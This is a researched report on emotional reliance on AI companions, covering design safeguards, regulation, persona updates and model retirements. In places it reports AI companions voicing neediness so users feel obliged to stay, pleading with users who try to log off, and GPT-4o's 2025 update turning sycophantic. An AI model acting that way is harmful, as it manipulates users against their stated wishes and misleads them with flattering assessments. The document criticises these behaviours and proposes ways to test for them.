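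Fading means giving less help as the person improves, much as a therapist reduces the hours a patient wears a brace. It only makes sense for abilities that can grow or return. A person with motor neurone disease needs more help over time, so fading would be wrong for them. Fading also requires a way to tell whether the user is improving, which is hard to judge from assisted work. Nobody seems to have compared a fading assistant with one that gives constant help for long enough to recommend fading as a default.

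A planned break is a cruder alternative, but more evidence supports it. Two weeks after their break ended, participants in Zhao and colleagues' study reported using AI less than the comparison group did. The usage records some participants shared showed no reliable difference, so the break may have changed their opinion of AI more than their habits.

### Break reminders

Reminders to take a break are cheap to implement and easy for regulators to check, which probably explains their popularity with lawmakers, but they are likely to miss most unhealthy reliance. In the British trial, attachment grew from conversations of five to ten minutes, too short to trigger a reminder set for two or three hours. Zhao and colleagues found that people's daily time with AI did not predict how much their loneliness eased without it.

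Many reminders also tell users that they are talking to a machine. This helps users who have been misled, but most of Chen and Hiniker's participants already knew. One man sent his AI companion photographs of his bad staff meals, and she replied that she wished she could cook for him. He was deeply moved, though he said, "She actually knows that she's virtual and I also know it myself."

A reminder might help more if the user asks for it. Someone who has decided to be in bed by eleven could ask the assistant to say goodnight at 10:45. No trial has compared reminders that users request with ones they don't.

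### Claims of need or love

The British trial gives some support to limiting how far an assistant claims to have feelings for its user, but it did not isolate the effect of those claims, because the warmer versions also joked more and showed more personality. The results also do not support making an assistant cold. Almost 16% of people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse for doing so, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others, and the warmer versions lifted people's mood for a while after each conversation.

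A sensible limit would let an assistant express warmth but not need. It could still say "That sounds like a miserable day," which doesn't require anything from the user. But when a student told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying, it answered that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He then had to reassure it. People who feel responsible for a companion have a reason to keep using it whether or not it helps them, so expressions of need like this are the first thing to remove.

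*Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) argues that conversational AI should be treated mainly as a tool that supports human relationships, because simulated empathy draws people into an exchange in which only they disclose anything. The paper is right that the exchange is one-sided. But Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that even people who use an assistant as a tool may see less of other people, so calling it a tool will not prevent it from displacing human contact.

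### Clean exits

When a user says goodnight, the assistant should say goodnight and let them leave. This design choice has the strongest case of those discussed here, because the tactics it rules out keep people in the conversation against their stated wishes and bring them no enjoyment. The companion app Flourish does without them.

The rule needs one exception. If a user signs off just after mentioning suicide, the assistant should ask whether they are safe and give them a number to call, even though that prolongs the conversation.

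An assistant should make it as easy for users to leave permanently as to end a conversation for the night. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept the end of a relationship gracefully, which they can do without cutting the farewell short. Many people evidently want time to say goodbye, since 44% of participants chose to spend extra time doing so with their AI at the end of the British trial.

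### Portable memory

Portable memory lets users take their notes, preferences and conversations to another service. It is the only one of these choices that directly addresses exposure to one provider. If Hamid could give a new assistant the sentences he had accepted over two years, he might lose an afternoon instead of a month.

Ease of export matters a great deal. 凤凰网 reports that one Chinese platform made users select messages one at a time, which is unworkable for someone with 35,000 of them. Three days before the shutdown, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, released a free tool that exported everything, and more than 200 people saved the instructions.

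There are two objections to making an assistant's memory portable. Conversations contain other people's secrets as well as the user's, and making them easier for the user to copy also makes them easier for a thief or a jealous husband to copy. Portable memory can also preserve a reliance that was already unhealthy. The Chinese user who had modelled a companion on her ex-boyfriend told Sixth Tone that it made her cling to the past, and an export would let her keep doing so elsewhere.

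However, removing memory altogether would be a poor safeguard. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that remembered earlier conversations and others a model that didn't. Participants noticed the difference, but memory had little effect on most measures of attachment and none on wellbeing.

### How laboratories test for emotional reliance

AI companies took up the subject gradually. According to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o, published in August 2024, had about 300 words on human-like behaviour and emotional reliance. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It was concerned about exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, and estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

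That definition covers displaced relationships well and loss of control fairly well, but it leaves out lost ability and the risk from the provider's future decisions. A company has an obvious reason not to dwell on that risk, since it makes those decisions.

Researchers study reliance by measuring either users or models. Fang and colleagues gave users a questionnaire about needing the chatbot and feeling distress when separated from it. OpenAI's researchers also used automated classifiers to find emotional cues in the conversations. Kirk and colleagues sent 100 test messages to each of 100 models and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by almost a point a year between 2023 and 2025.

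Testing the model is quick enough to do before every release, but it cannot show how months of use affect people. In the British trial, four weeks of conversations affected people's wish for an AI companion, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

Message counts can also mislead because they don't show how messages are distributed among users. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. If 1,000 people sent 100 messages each, the 1,900 personal messages could come from all of them, at about two each, or from 19 people who sent only personal messages.

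A more useful release test would run long simulated conversations in which the user, for example, says goodbye, turns down a friend's invitation in order to keep chatting, or mentions having resolved to use the assistant less. Testers would then check whether the model let the user leave, spoke well of the friend and supported the resolution. After release, the company would still need to follow a sample of consenting users for a year or more and ask them the questions in the table of four tests.

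### The Chinese and Californian rules

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect at the start of 2026, and China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The table's information on China comes from Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Its information on California comes from the law's text in ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

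| Subject | China | California |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that it is AI | Required | Required if a reasonable person would be misled, and for known minors |
| Breaks | Reminder for every two hours of continuous use | Reminder at least every three hours for known minors |
| Emotional dependence | Services may not induce it or damage users' real relationships | Not covered |
| Leaving | Service must stop promptly when asked and not obstruct the user | Not covered |
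| Chat history | Users can copy and delete it | Not covered by this law |
| Minors | No virtual partners or relatives | Steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions |
| Suicide and self-harm | Provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Published procedures and referral to crisis services |

California's SB 243 mainly covers disclosure and crises. From July 2027, companies must report every year how often they refer users to crisis services. According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version would also have stopped companies from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use a chatbot more. Lawmakers dropped that part, so nothing in the law directly forbids a companion chatbot from pleading with an adult who is trying to log off.

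China's rules do forbid it, and they cover more of the factors that the trials suggest matter. But they apply only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction. Xinhua (2026) confirms that they exclude work assistants and educational tools. They therefore leave out the kind of use that Zhao and colleagues studied, along with nearly all loss of skill.

The fines are small, with a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about 30,000 dollars) even when a violation harms someone's life or health. But the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, and a company that cannot tell what counts as inducing dependence may decide that companions are not worth the risk. That could be partly why Doubao and Qwen removed their companions on the day the rules took effect.

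The vagueness of the rules is a fault. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an earlier draft told providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence. It also required "emotional companionship services" to let people leave freely, but never defined the term. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of human-like AI interaction services and how to achieve it"; 董 and 汪, 2026) argues that the final rules still need better definitions and identify vulnerable people by too simple a standard. It proposes taking mental condition into account, which would fit the risk better than age alone but would require companies to infer who is ill from private conversations.

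### The charge of paternalism

Li told Sixth Tone that her companion, a character from a video game, had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt. An adult in her position might fairly ask why a designer or a ministry should decide that five hours a day is too much. Disabled people have particular reason to be wary of such decisions, because professionals have long decided which kinds of help were good for them.

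The science does not justify treating attachment to AI as an illness. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but that the evidence falls short of showing a distinct behavioural addiction. Some users describe their own use as compulsive, and they deserve to be believed, but a company cannot identify them by how many hours they spend with an assistant or how much affection they feel for it.

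Much of the charge of paternalism fails because these measures protect or expand users' choices. A clean exit lets users leave when they say they want to, and portable memory makes it easier for them to switch to another assistant. Both require the company, rather than the user, to give something up.

Helping people keep their own resolutions is also defensible. The man who could not stay away from Kindroid had already decided to leave. An app could let him set a weekly limit and make him wait a day before raising it. His wish to return at midnight is as much his own as his wish to stay away, but he chose the delay knowing what that urge was like, and he can still change his mind.

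Limits on an assistant's claims of love are harder to defend when an adult has asked for such claims. Someone who sets up a romance with a jealous vampire wants the character to be jealous, and a rule that made it considerate would spoil the story. A reasonable compromise is to leave claims of love out of general assistants by default, allow them in fiction that an adult has chosen, and provide a command that immediately stops the fiction, even if the character would object. The case for firm limits is much stronger for children, and both China and California have separate rules for them.

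Measures that withhold help need the most care because users bear the consequences of a mistake. A school may reasonably require its pupils to try a problem before the assistant explains it, but Hamid should be able to turn that setting off permanently.

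## Changing an assistant's personality

Changing a companion's personality can hurt users more than removing the companion, because what remains looks like the companion but doesn't behave like it. When the companion app Soulmate closed, its users knew what they had lost. In February 2023, Replika users found that their companions had the same names and memories but now rejected them.

*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose AI companion had changed or disappeared. It describes one possible result as ambiguous loss, the unresolved grief people feel when someone is absent in one sense and present in another. Relatives of people with dementia often feel this. There is no funeral, and friends cannot see the loss. A user whose companion has changed also has to keep deciding whether to talk to it.

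The Replika and Soulmate cases cannot show whether changes are worse than removals on average, because only Soulmate's users were warned. One advantage of a change is that the company can undo it, as Replika's maker did for existing customers after seven weeks.

### Which traits make it the same character

Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, suggests why keeping the account and chat history is not enough to make an assistant seem the same to its user. Over time, a user forms a picture of a particular agent that covers how to recognise it (by its voice, for example), what it is usually like, and who it is in relation to the user, including shared jokes and how it responds to bad news. After a change, the user compares the agent with this picture, and some details count far more than others. An update that preserved nearly everything about an assistant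 could still make it seem like a stranger if it changed how the assistant says goodnight.

Stored memory can fail in the same way. Software that summarizes old conversations might reduce months of late-night talks to a note that the user likes to be comforted. The note would be accurate, but it would leave out how the user and the assistant developed their own way of talking when the user needed comfort.

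Nobody has directly tested Ru's theory, which is mainly about robots, so its support comes from related subjects. In a short 2013 experiment with an agent that moved between bodies, the agent's memory of earlier interactions affected how competent people thought it was but was not enough to convince them that it was the same agent. Research on the husbands and wives of people with dementia linked the feeling of having lost the old relationship to communication difficulties and challenging behaviour, but not reliably to overall cognitive decline, so the kind of change may matter more than the amount.

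People also disagree about whether an update has changed the companion or only the technology around it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users typically think of the companion as separate from the technology that hosts it. After similar updates, some users looked for a technical fix, some grieved and others drifted away. Someone who thinks the company has put a filter between them and an unchanged companion has reason to look for a way around it, while someone who thinks the companion is gone does not. The new model's replies can influence which view a user takes. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community, one user reported that GPT-5 had replied that it was not the same as their earlier companion.

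### How close Replika users felt

De Freitas and colleagues documented the backlash against Replika's update by counting Reddit posts. They also ran surveys and experiments on identity discontinuity, the perception that an assistant is no longer the same individual.

In the first survey, Replika users rated their relationships with their companion and with various people, apps and brands. They rated how satisfied and supported they felt and, using the overlapping circles, how close they were. Replika scored above a close friend on all three measures, and only a close family member scored higher. Thirty-seven percent of users regarded their Replika as a partner.

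The participants were not typical people, or even typical users. The researchers recruited them from Replika's online communities. The participants felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which the researchers took as a sign that they might be unusually reclusive. High closeness ratings also don't establish attachment in the psychologist's sense, and the studies in the review that Dolan describes didn't show it either.

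The second survey asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their companion no longer existed, and then to imagine the same of a pet and five favourite things, including a car, an app and a voice assistant. They rated how disappointed they would be and how much they would mourn, each from 0 to 100. Expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, which was lower than for a pet (75) but higher than for everything else, including a favourite brand (47). Replika stood out much less on expected disappointment, which averaged 75 for both Replika and a favourite app.

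That contrast suggests that people weren't simply using strong words for annoyance, since Replika should then have stood out on disappointment as well. But respondents were predicting their reactions to an imagined loss, and Replika's chief executive helped to distribute the survey, so it might have attracted the app's keenest supporters.

### Experiments on identity discontinuity

Two experiments included a wider range of AI companion users, 320 in the first and 302 in the second. Each participant read about a randomly assigned, imaginary update to their companion, then rated how much they would mourn, whether the companion was still the same individual, and whether the new version was worth less to them than the original.

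| Imagined update | Average mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Companion thinks and acts as before | 8 |
| As before, with an option to return to the original | 16 |
| Companion turns cold and rejects the user | 51 |
| Turns cold, with an option to return to the original | 39 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Companion thinks and acts as before | 14 |
| Understands language much better | 21 |
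| Can talk to thousands more people, and loves over 600 of them | 40 |

The cold update had a very large effect on mourning, raising it by roughly 32 points. Identity discontinuity statistically accounted for about 31 of those points. Discontinuity also explained why people valued the new version less. In a further study, removing a companion's facial expressions disrupted its identity less than coldness or the loss of erotic roleplay did.

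The experiments establish that the imagined updates caused the expected mourning. They are less conclusive about whether perceived discontinuity led to that mourning, because they did not assign participants to perceive it. Participants also rated discontinuity on the same page as mourning, so someone upset by the story might have agreed with both sets of statements. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of real users, taken shortly after the 2023 update, that supports the same explanation. Users who thought their companion's identity had changed mourned more and had worse mental health. That survey involved a real loss, but it could only show a correlation.

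The second experiment also suggests that discontinuity alone does not cause much mourning. Better language skills raised discontinuity from 18 to 46 out of 100, but mourning rose by only 7 points. Learning that the companion loved 600 other people raised discontinuity a little further, to 57, and mourning nearly doubled. Jealousy probably explains some of that increase. Apparently, a companion can become rather different without users grieving much, provided the relationship survives.

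Giving people the option to return to the original companion reduced mourning after the cold update by about a quarter, mainly by making the update seem less like a change of identity. The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the data; they had expected the option to soften the grief that followed from a perceived change of identity. When the companion had not changed, the same option roughly doubled mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

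### Refitting and reprogramming devices

Clinicians often change how devices behave. An audiologist may raise the volume of a new hearing aid in steps over several weeks, because a technically correct setting can sound harsh to someone used to hearing less. People with cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, return for repeated adjustments in the first months. People who get a new leg prosthesis also get walking practice.

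This fits the comparator model of agency, in which a change to the device makes the user's predictions wrong, so the feeling of control should weaken until the user learns to predict its behaviour again. Hamid, the invented stroke survivor, would have the same problem if an update changed the sentences his assistant suggested. A gradual change, some practice and the option to restore his old settings would all help him.

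Evidence on how such changes affect embodiment is limited. Bekrater-Bodmann questioned leg amputees twice, and 16 of them changed prostheses between the two rounds. Their answers can't be used to work out how long relearning takes, and a new leg is a bigger change than an adjustment to the old one.

Relearning also does not address the problem Carol would have if her companion Edmund changed. She could become fluent at talking to the new version and still think he was someone else.

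### OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became so flattering and agreeable that the company reversed the update within days. OpenAI said afterwards that its automated tests had looked good and that the few users who tried the new version beforehand had liked it, although some expert testers had correctly sensed that its behaviour was slightly off. Flattery is hard to detect by asking people whether they like a reply, because it is meant to please them.

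The change to GPT-5 that August, by contrast, reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic, Boles writes. According to Wu, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's advances over GPT-4o. The company later acknowledged that some users preferred the older model's conversational style and needed more time to adapt.

The backlash against GPT-5 was weaker than the one against Replika's update. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that users expressed more sadness after Replika's update and more often said they had lost the companion's persona entirely. That fits the experiments, since Replika's companions had begun to reject their users. But the difference may also be due to Replika being built for intimacy and its maker giving no warning, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance.

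OpenAI's third change applied to individual conversations. On 2 September 2025 the company announced a router that would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, even if the user had chosen a different model. On 27 September ChatGPT head Nick Turley confirmed that the system could "switch mid-chat" when the subject was sensitive or emotional.

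It makes sense to give such conversations to the model that handles them best, but the switch comes when a user has just confided something painful, and it replaces the character they confided in with one that has a different manner. Somebody like Carol could easily feel rejected. OpenAI could avoid much of this by giving every model in the router the same persona and telling users when and why a switch happens.

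### Did the newer models lose empathy?

Many people who campaigned for GPT-4o said that its successors lacked empathy. In March 2026, Keeman and Keeman tested this claim for *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six of the kind people have with a companion. They covered situations such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager looking for an AI friend, and each had ten fixed user messages. The researchers ran every conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models. Another language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

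| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful or unqualified advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the changes in the other two rows were reliable. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o was better at keeping to safe advice, scoring 9.68 against 7.64. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handle risk for a loss of empathy.

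The scores undermine the claim that newer models cannot recognise or acknowledge feelings, but they don't show that users imagined the change. The rubric covered validating an emotion and reflecting it back, and a model can do both in a way that a particular user finds flat. It did not cover teasing, affection or a shared history, and the scripted user had no history to share. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room to tell them apart.

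The researchers also did not test quite the same assistants that people were comparing. They used the small GPT-5-mini, not the full GPT-5, and accessed the models through the developer API, with an instruction to be warm. The GPT-4o in the API may not have been the version that people knew from ChatGPT. The researchers also did the scoring on their own commercial platform. A fairer test of the complaint would have GPT-4o's long-term users talk to both models without knowing which was which.

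### A procedure for changing a persona

1. **Decide which traits must stay fixed.** Ask long-term users what would make the assistant seem like someone else, then check by changing one trait at a time, because people may not know which ones they rely on. The list should include habits specific to the relationship, such as nicknames and routines.
2. **Test the old and new versions blind.** The testers should be long-term users, since newcomers have no earlier character to miss. Some of them should get the old version again, to show how many people report a change when there is none.
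3. **Announce the change, and describe what will feel different.** *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study of the social robot Moxie in which warning users before an interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, particularly among the more attached. That study concerned endings, so the benefit for changes is an inference.
4. **Offer style controls and a way back.** Users could set warmth, humour and length for themselves. Ru predicts that people accept a change more readily if they have had a say in it, though nobody has tested this. An update that leaves the persona alone needs no button for going back, given what the offer did in the first experiment.
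5. **Release the new version in stages.** Choose at random who gets it first, so that those who wait can serve as a comparison group.
6. **Keep monitoring.** Small changes that each seem acceptable could add up, so compare each version with the one from a year ago as well as with the last.

Suppose a companion app with 500,000 regular users wants to move its persona to a new model. The team recruits 400 people who have used the app for at least six months and tells them they will spend a week with either the current version or a new one. At the end of the week, the team asks them whether the persona is still the same character. Of the 200 with the current version, 16 say no (8%), presumably because people looking for a change tend to find one. Of the 200 with the new version, 48 say no (24%). The update therefore raises the share who say no by about 16 percentage points, give or take 7. The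 team had decided beforehand to accept an increase of no more than 5 points, so the new version fails.

Most of the 48 complain that the replies have become brisk and the teasing has stopped. The team rewrites the system prompt to restore the teasing and repeats the test with 400 other people. This time 8% and 11% say no. The gap is 3 points, but the margin of error for groups this size is about 6, so the true gap could still be over the limit.

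The team then gives the new version to 5,000 randomly chosen users and compares them with 5,000 who keep the old one. If 2,000 people in each group answer and the percentages stay the same, the margin shrinks to about 2 points and the update just passes. The team should also check how many people in each group stopped using the app, because the most upset users may have left without answering.

Even then, 3% of 500,000 people is 15,000 who would feel that their companion had become someone else, which is a strong reason to keep the old version available for a while. The yearly comparison also matters because five updates that each pass at 3 points could add up to 15 points.

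When the company monitors users after an update, it should distinguish relearning from grief. If people like Hamid accept seven in ten suggested sentences before the update, four in ten the week after and seven in ten again a month later, they have relearned the tool. Carol might chat as much as ever while missing the old Edmund, so the company would have to ask her how she feels about the change.

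### When the valued trait is harmful

Blind tests measure whether users notice a change and which version they prefer, but not whether a trait is good for people. Users can prefer a flattering assistant, for example, even when the flattery is bad for them.

The company can often remove the flattery and keep the warmth. Suppose a man tells his assistant he is about to put his savings into a café that sells only soup. A flattering assistant would call the idea brilliant, and a colder one would list seven risks. A warm but honest assistant could tell him that it can see how much he cares about the café, then say plainly that he shouldn't stake all his savings on it. To check for flattery, testers can submit the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the assistant rates the user's plan 8 out of 10 and the stranger's 5, the 3-point difference is flattery. An update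 should bring that difference close to zero without changing the assistant's jokes or nicknames.

Some users will still feel the loss, because the praise was part of what they valued. It seems fair for an assistant to flatter an adult who knowingly asks for it. But when an assistant flatters by default, the user takes the praise as an honest opinion and may spend his savings because of it. The option to go back should therefore restore the old tone but not the inflated assessments.

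It is better for a company to tell users that it is removing the flattery, because they would want to know about the change and that earlier praise was unreliable. Fading the flattery out over several months so that nobody notices would probably cause less distress than a sudden change, but it would work by hiding this from them. If the trait is dangerous, it is better to remove it at once and explain afterwards.

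The same reasoning applies to how an assistant responds in a crisis. No user should be able to switch back to a version that overlooks a child's self-harm, however much they liked its manner. But a company that defends a new personality as safer should check each kind of situation separately, because in Keeman and Keeman's tests the old model would have given safer advice to someone having panic attacks.

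## Retiring a model

A company can undo a persona change that goes badly, but users cannot undo the retirement of a model that runs only on the company's servers, because they have no copy of it. They cannot keep it running themselves, as Markus Möllmann-Bohle, the electrical engineer, did with his headache implant after its maker closed.

Some protections that ethicists and lawyers have proposed for people with implants make sense only for hardware, but others would work for AI models too.

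### When ending support becomes abandonment

In the usual medical sense, doctors abandon a patient if they stop treatment without adequate notice or help in finding other care. In 2024, Okun, Marjenin and colleagues, in *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment*, adapted this idea to implants. Only seven of the 734 articles they searched dealt with the subject, so the definition rests mainly on the judgement of the eleven authors, two of whom had implants themselves. Any one of four failures can count as abandonment:

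- failing to tell patients, when they consent, what plans exist for medical, technical and financial support, or that none exist
- failing to give reasonable support until the end of the device's labelled lifetime
- failing to deal with immediate needs, such as an infection or a device that needs reprogramming
- ending a trial without having covered continued access in the consent process, and without a reasonable effort to arrange it for those who benefit.

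Stopping a trial because the device is unsafe or ineffective is not abandonment, provided the researchers told participants beforehand that this could happen, told them when it did, and directed them to other treatment.

A company can also retire a model without abandoning anybody if it meets the same conditions: it tells people when they sign up that models do not last, gives them notice and helps them find a substitute. OpenAI did not give users adequate notice when it first removed GPT-4o in August 2025. GPT-5 was probably an adequate substitute for someone like Owen, the invented programmer, but not for someone like Carol, who talks to a persona called Edmund every evening.

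The labelled lifetime is harder to transfer to assistants, since most don't have one. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* comes closest, listing the earliest date on which each current Claude model might retire. For Claude Fable 5.2 it is 9 November 2027, a year after release. These dates are tentative, but they would help someone choosing an assistant for Hamid, the invented stroke survivor, who would need time to get used to a replacement.

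### Which exit plans would work for a model

In *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned*, Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues propose that makers pay into a fund, an escrow account (in which a third party holds money until it is needed) or compulsory insurance. In *Neural Implants*, Saver and Saver (2026) argue that ethics boards should require something similar before a trial starts, because a bankrupt company cannot keep its promises.

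Escrow would work for small companion apps. Suppose an app has 20,000 users and costs 2 dollars per user per month to run. With 120,000 dollars in escrow, somebody could keep it running for three months after the company failed, long enough for people to save their conversations and say goodbye. Escrow would not have helped GPT-4o's users, because OpenAI was still in business and chose to withdraw the model.

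Shared technical standards would also help to some extent. Saver and Saver note that replacing an implant's battery would be much easier if every company used the same one. The equivalent for assistants is a common file format for memories, instructions and conversations, which should be far easier to agree on than surgical hardware. But a standard battery does the same job in any device that takes it, whereas two models given the same notes will write different replies. A common format would give Owen most of what he needs and Hamid a good part of it, but Carol might still lose Edmund even if everything else were preserved.

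Kouvas and colleagues also want companies to deposit designs and software documentation in a secure repository. When the headache implant's maker collapsed, doctors lost access to the proprietary software they needed to recalibrate it. For a model, the deposit would be the weights, the system prompt and the software needed to run it. In one respect this is better than depositing implant designs, because anyone with the files and enough computing power could run the same model without manufacturing anything. But the company would be handing over its most valuable property, and if the files leaked, it could no longer control who used the model or how.

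A written exit plan is the proposal that best transfers to AI assistants. Higgins, Blakely and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendations on post-trial responsibility in implantable neural device research*, report 11 recommendations from an Australian panel of 24 experts. The panel recommended that investigators explain at the start what support will continue and who will provide it, and plan for the harm that ending that support could do. It also recommended that ethics committees consider requiring psychological support after a trial if earlier trials found that removing similar devices caused distress. The panel included patient advocates but no one who had used such an implant, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

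Saver and Saver would add stated criteria for ending support, and a review by neutral outsiders whenever a company cites safety or lack of benefit as its reason. They also suggest "legacy programs" that keep a device supported if its maker is sold. These measures could apply to models too, and should be easier to arrange because a solvent company chooses when to retire a model, while a company going bankrupt may have little time to prepare.

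The law requires very little of this, even for implants. Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026) find in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* that American courts have so far refused to recognise a right to keep using an experimental treatment after a trial. They argue for planned access anyway, partly because participants have had brain surgery and may depend on the device for life. Chatbot users have taken no comparable risk, so a company owes them less. Its obligations to them probably depend on what it promised and how far it encouraged them to rely on the model.

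### The terms companies have offered

| Retirement | Notice or grace period | What users could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Use GPT-5, until OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Use newer models, with settings for warmth and enthusiasm |
| Qwen's companions, July 2026 | None | No transfer period |
| Doubao's companions, July 2026 | Three months to transfer | Move characters to a sister app, Maoxiang |
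| Claude Opus 3, January 2026 | 189 days, for developers | Paying users of the Claude app could go on using it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, November 2026 | 61 days, for developers | Move to Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

OpenAI reversed the August removal of GPT-4o within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The second time, consumers were the users most likely to grieve but had the least notice, about two weeks. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside custom assistants until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) adds that OpenAI had given three months' notice for GPT-5, a model that inspired much less affection.

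Alibaba and ByteDance were responding to new rules that the Chinese authorities had issued in April, about three months before they took effect, according to Sixth Tone. Alibaba could therefore have warned users of Qwen's companions. Doubao's offer seemed better, but Doubao and Maoxiang run on separate servers, and users suspected that the transferred characters would not be the ones they knew. ByteDance planned to delete whatever remained on 15 October.

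Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The dates it publishes are for developer platforms, so the promise is less useful to people who only chat in the app. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for the models it deprecated in January and June 2025, but every retirement date it has set since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days after the announcement.

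Anthropic has gone further than this on preservation. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it commits to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A retired model could therefore be brought back, but the commitment doesn't give users access in the meantime. It also stops protecting them if the company fails, and company failure is what left many people with unsupported implants.

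Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3 when it retired the model, partly because so many users were fond of it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users of the app can keep using the model, and that developers can apply for access. Anthropic does not promise the same for later models.

### Why companies retire models

Companies usually retire models because of cost. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. OpenAI (2026) gave a similar reason for retiring GPT-4o, saying it wanted to focus on the models most people use. It added that newer models now had the personality improvements GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

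That figure resulted partly from OpenAI's own decisions. To Vima, carrying a Wall Street Journal report, notes that GPT-4o was available only to people paying at least 20 dollars a month, who had to pick it from a sub-menu for each new chat. Some people who would have preferred it presumably could not afford it or did not know it was there.

According to the same report, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found it hard to contain its potential for harm, a reason the company's announcement left out. Keegan, in *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control*, adds that a California judge had combined thirteen lawsuits alleging harm from ChatGPT. Several of the suits over GPT-4o accuse the company of causing a death, according to Dupré (2026). These are allegations, and a company might settle or withdraw a product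 without having been at fault.

How much notice a company should give depends on why it is retiring the model. It can calculate the cost of running an expensive model for another month, but keeping a dangerous one available that long may lead to a death. OpenAI's two weeks' notice doesn't quite fit either reason, since it is short for a harmless model and long for a deadly one. OpenAI may have thought the danger lay mainly in long personal conversations, which would explain why businesses could keep the model for longer. If so, it should have said that, though it may have stayed silent because the plaintiffs suing it could have quoted any admission in court.

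### How many people is 0.1%?

*OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* estimates that the "only 0.1%" of users who remained came to roughly 800,000 people a day. That is about the population of Seattle, and it assumes that ChatGPT had 800 million users in all. To Vima says there could have been hundreds of thousands.

Even 800,000 may understate the number of users, because it counts only the people who chose GPT-4o on a given day. Someone who talked to it every Monday and Thursday would not be counted on the other five days. If the average user chose it four days a week, 800,000 users a day would mean 1.4 million over the week (800,000 × 7 ÷ 4).

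Suppose a survey then found 60% of these people were only functionally dependent on the model, 10% had incorporated it and 30% had an interpersonal attachment to it. These percentages are invented, because nobody seems to have published real ones. They would mean 840,000 people like Owen, 140,000 like Hamid and 420,000 like Carol. If one in 200 of the people like Carol needed urgent help, that would be 2,100 people. A counsellor holding six conversations a day would complete 60 in two working weeks, so the company would need 35 counsellors.

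If retiring a model affects 0.1% of a companion app's 500,000 users, that is 500 people, and a small team could write to each of them. A company announcing a retirement should therefore publish the number of people affected as well as the percentage.

### The case for keeping old models available

If 800,000 people used GPT-4o every day and each paid at least 20 dollars a month, OpenAI received at least 16 million dollars a month from them. This suggests that a company could offer a legacy mode, in which people who want an old model pay what it costs to run. It does not show that GPT-4o covered its own costs, because the subscriptions were for all of ChatGPT and most of these users may have kept them after the model was retired.

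Anthropic's arrangement for Opus 3 is a version of this. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praises the promise to keep weights as a first step, but argues that companies still need to find practical ways to preserve access to older models.

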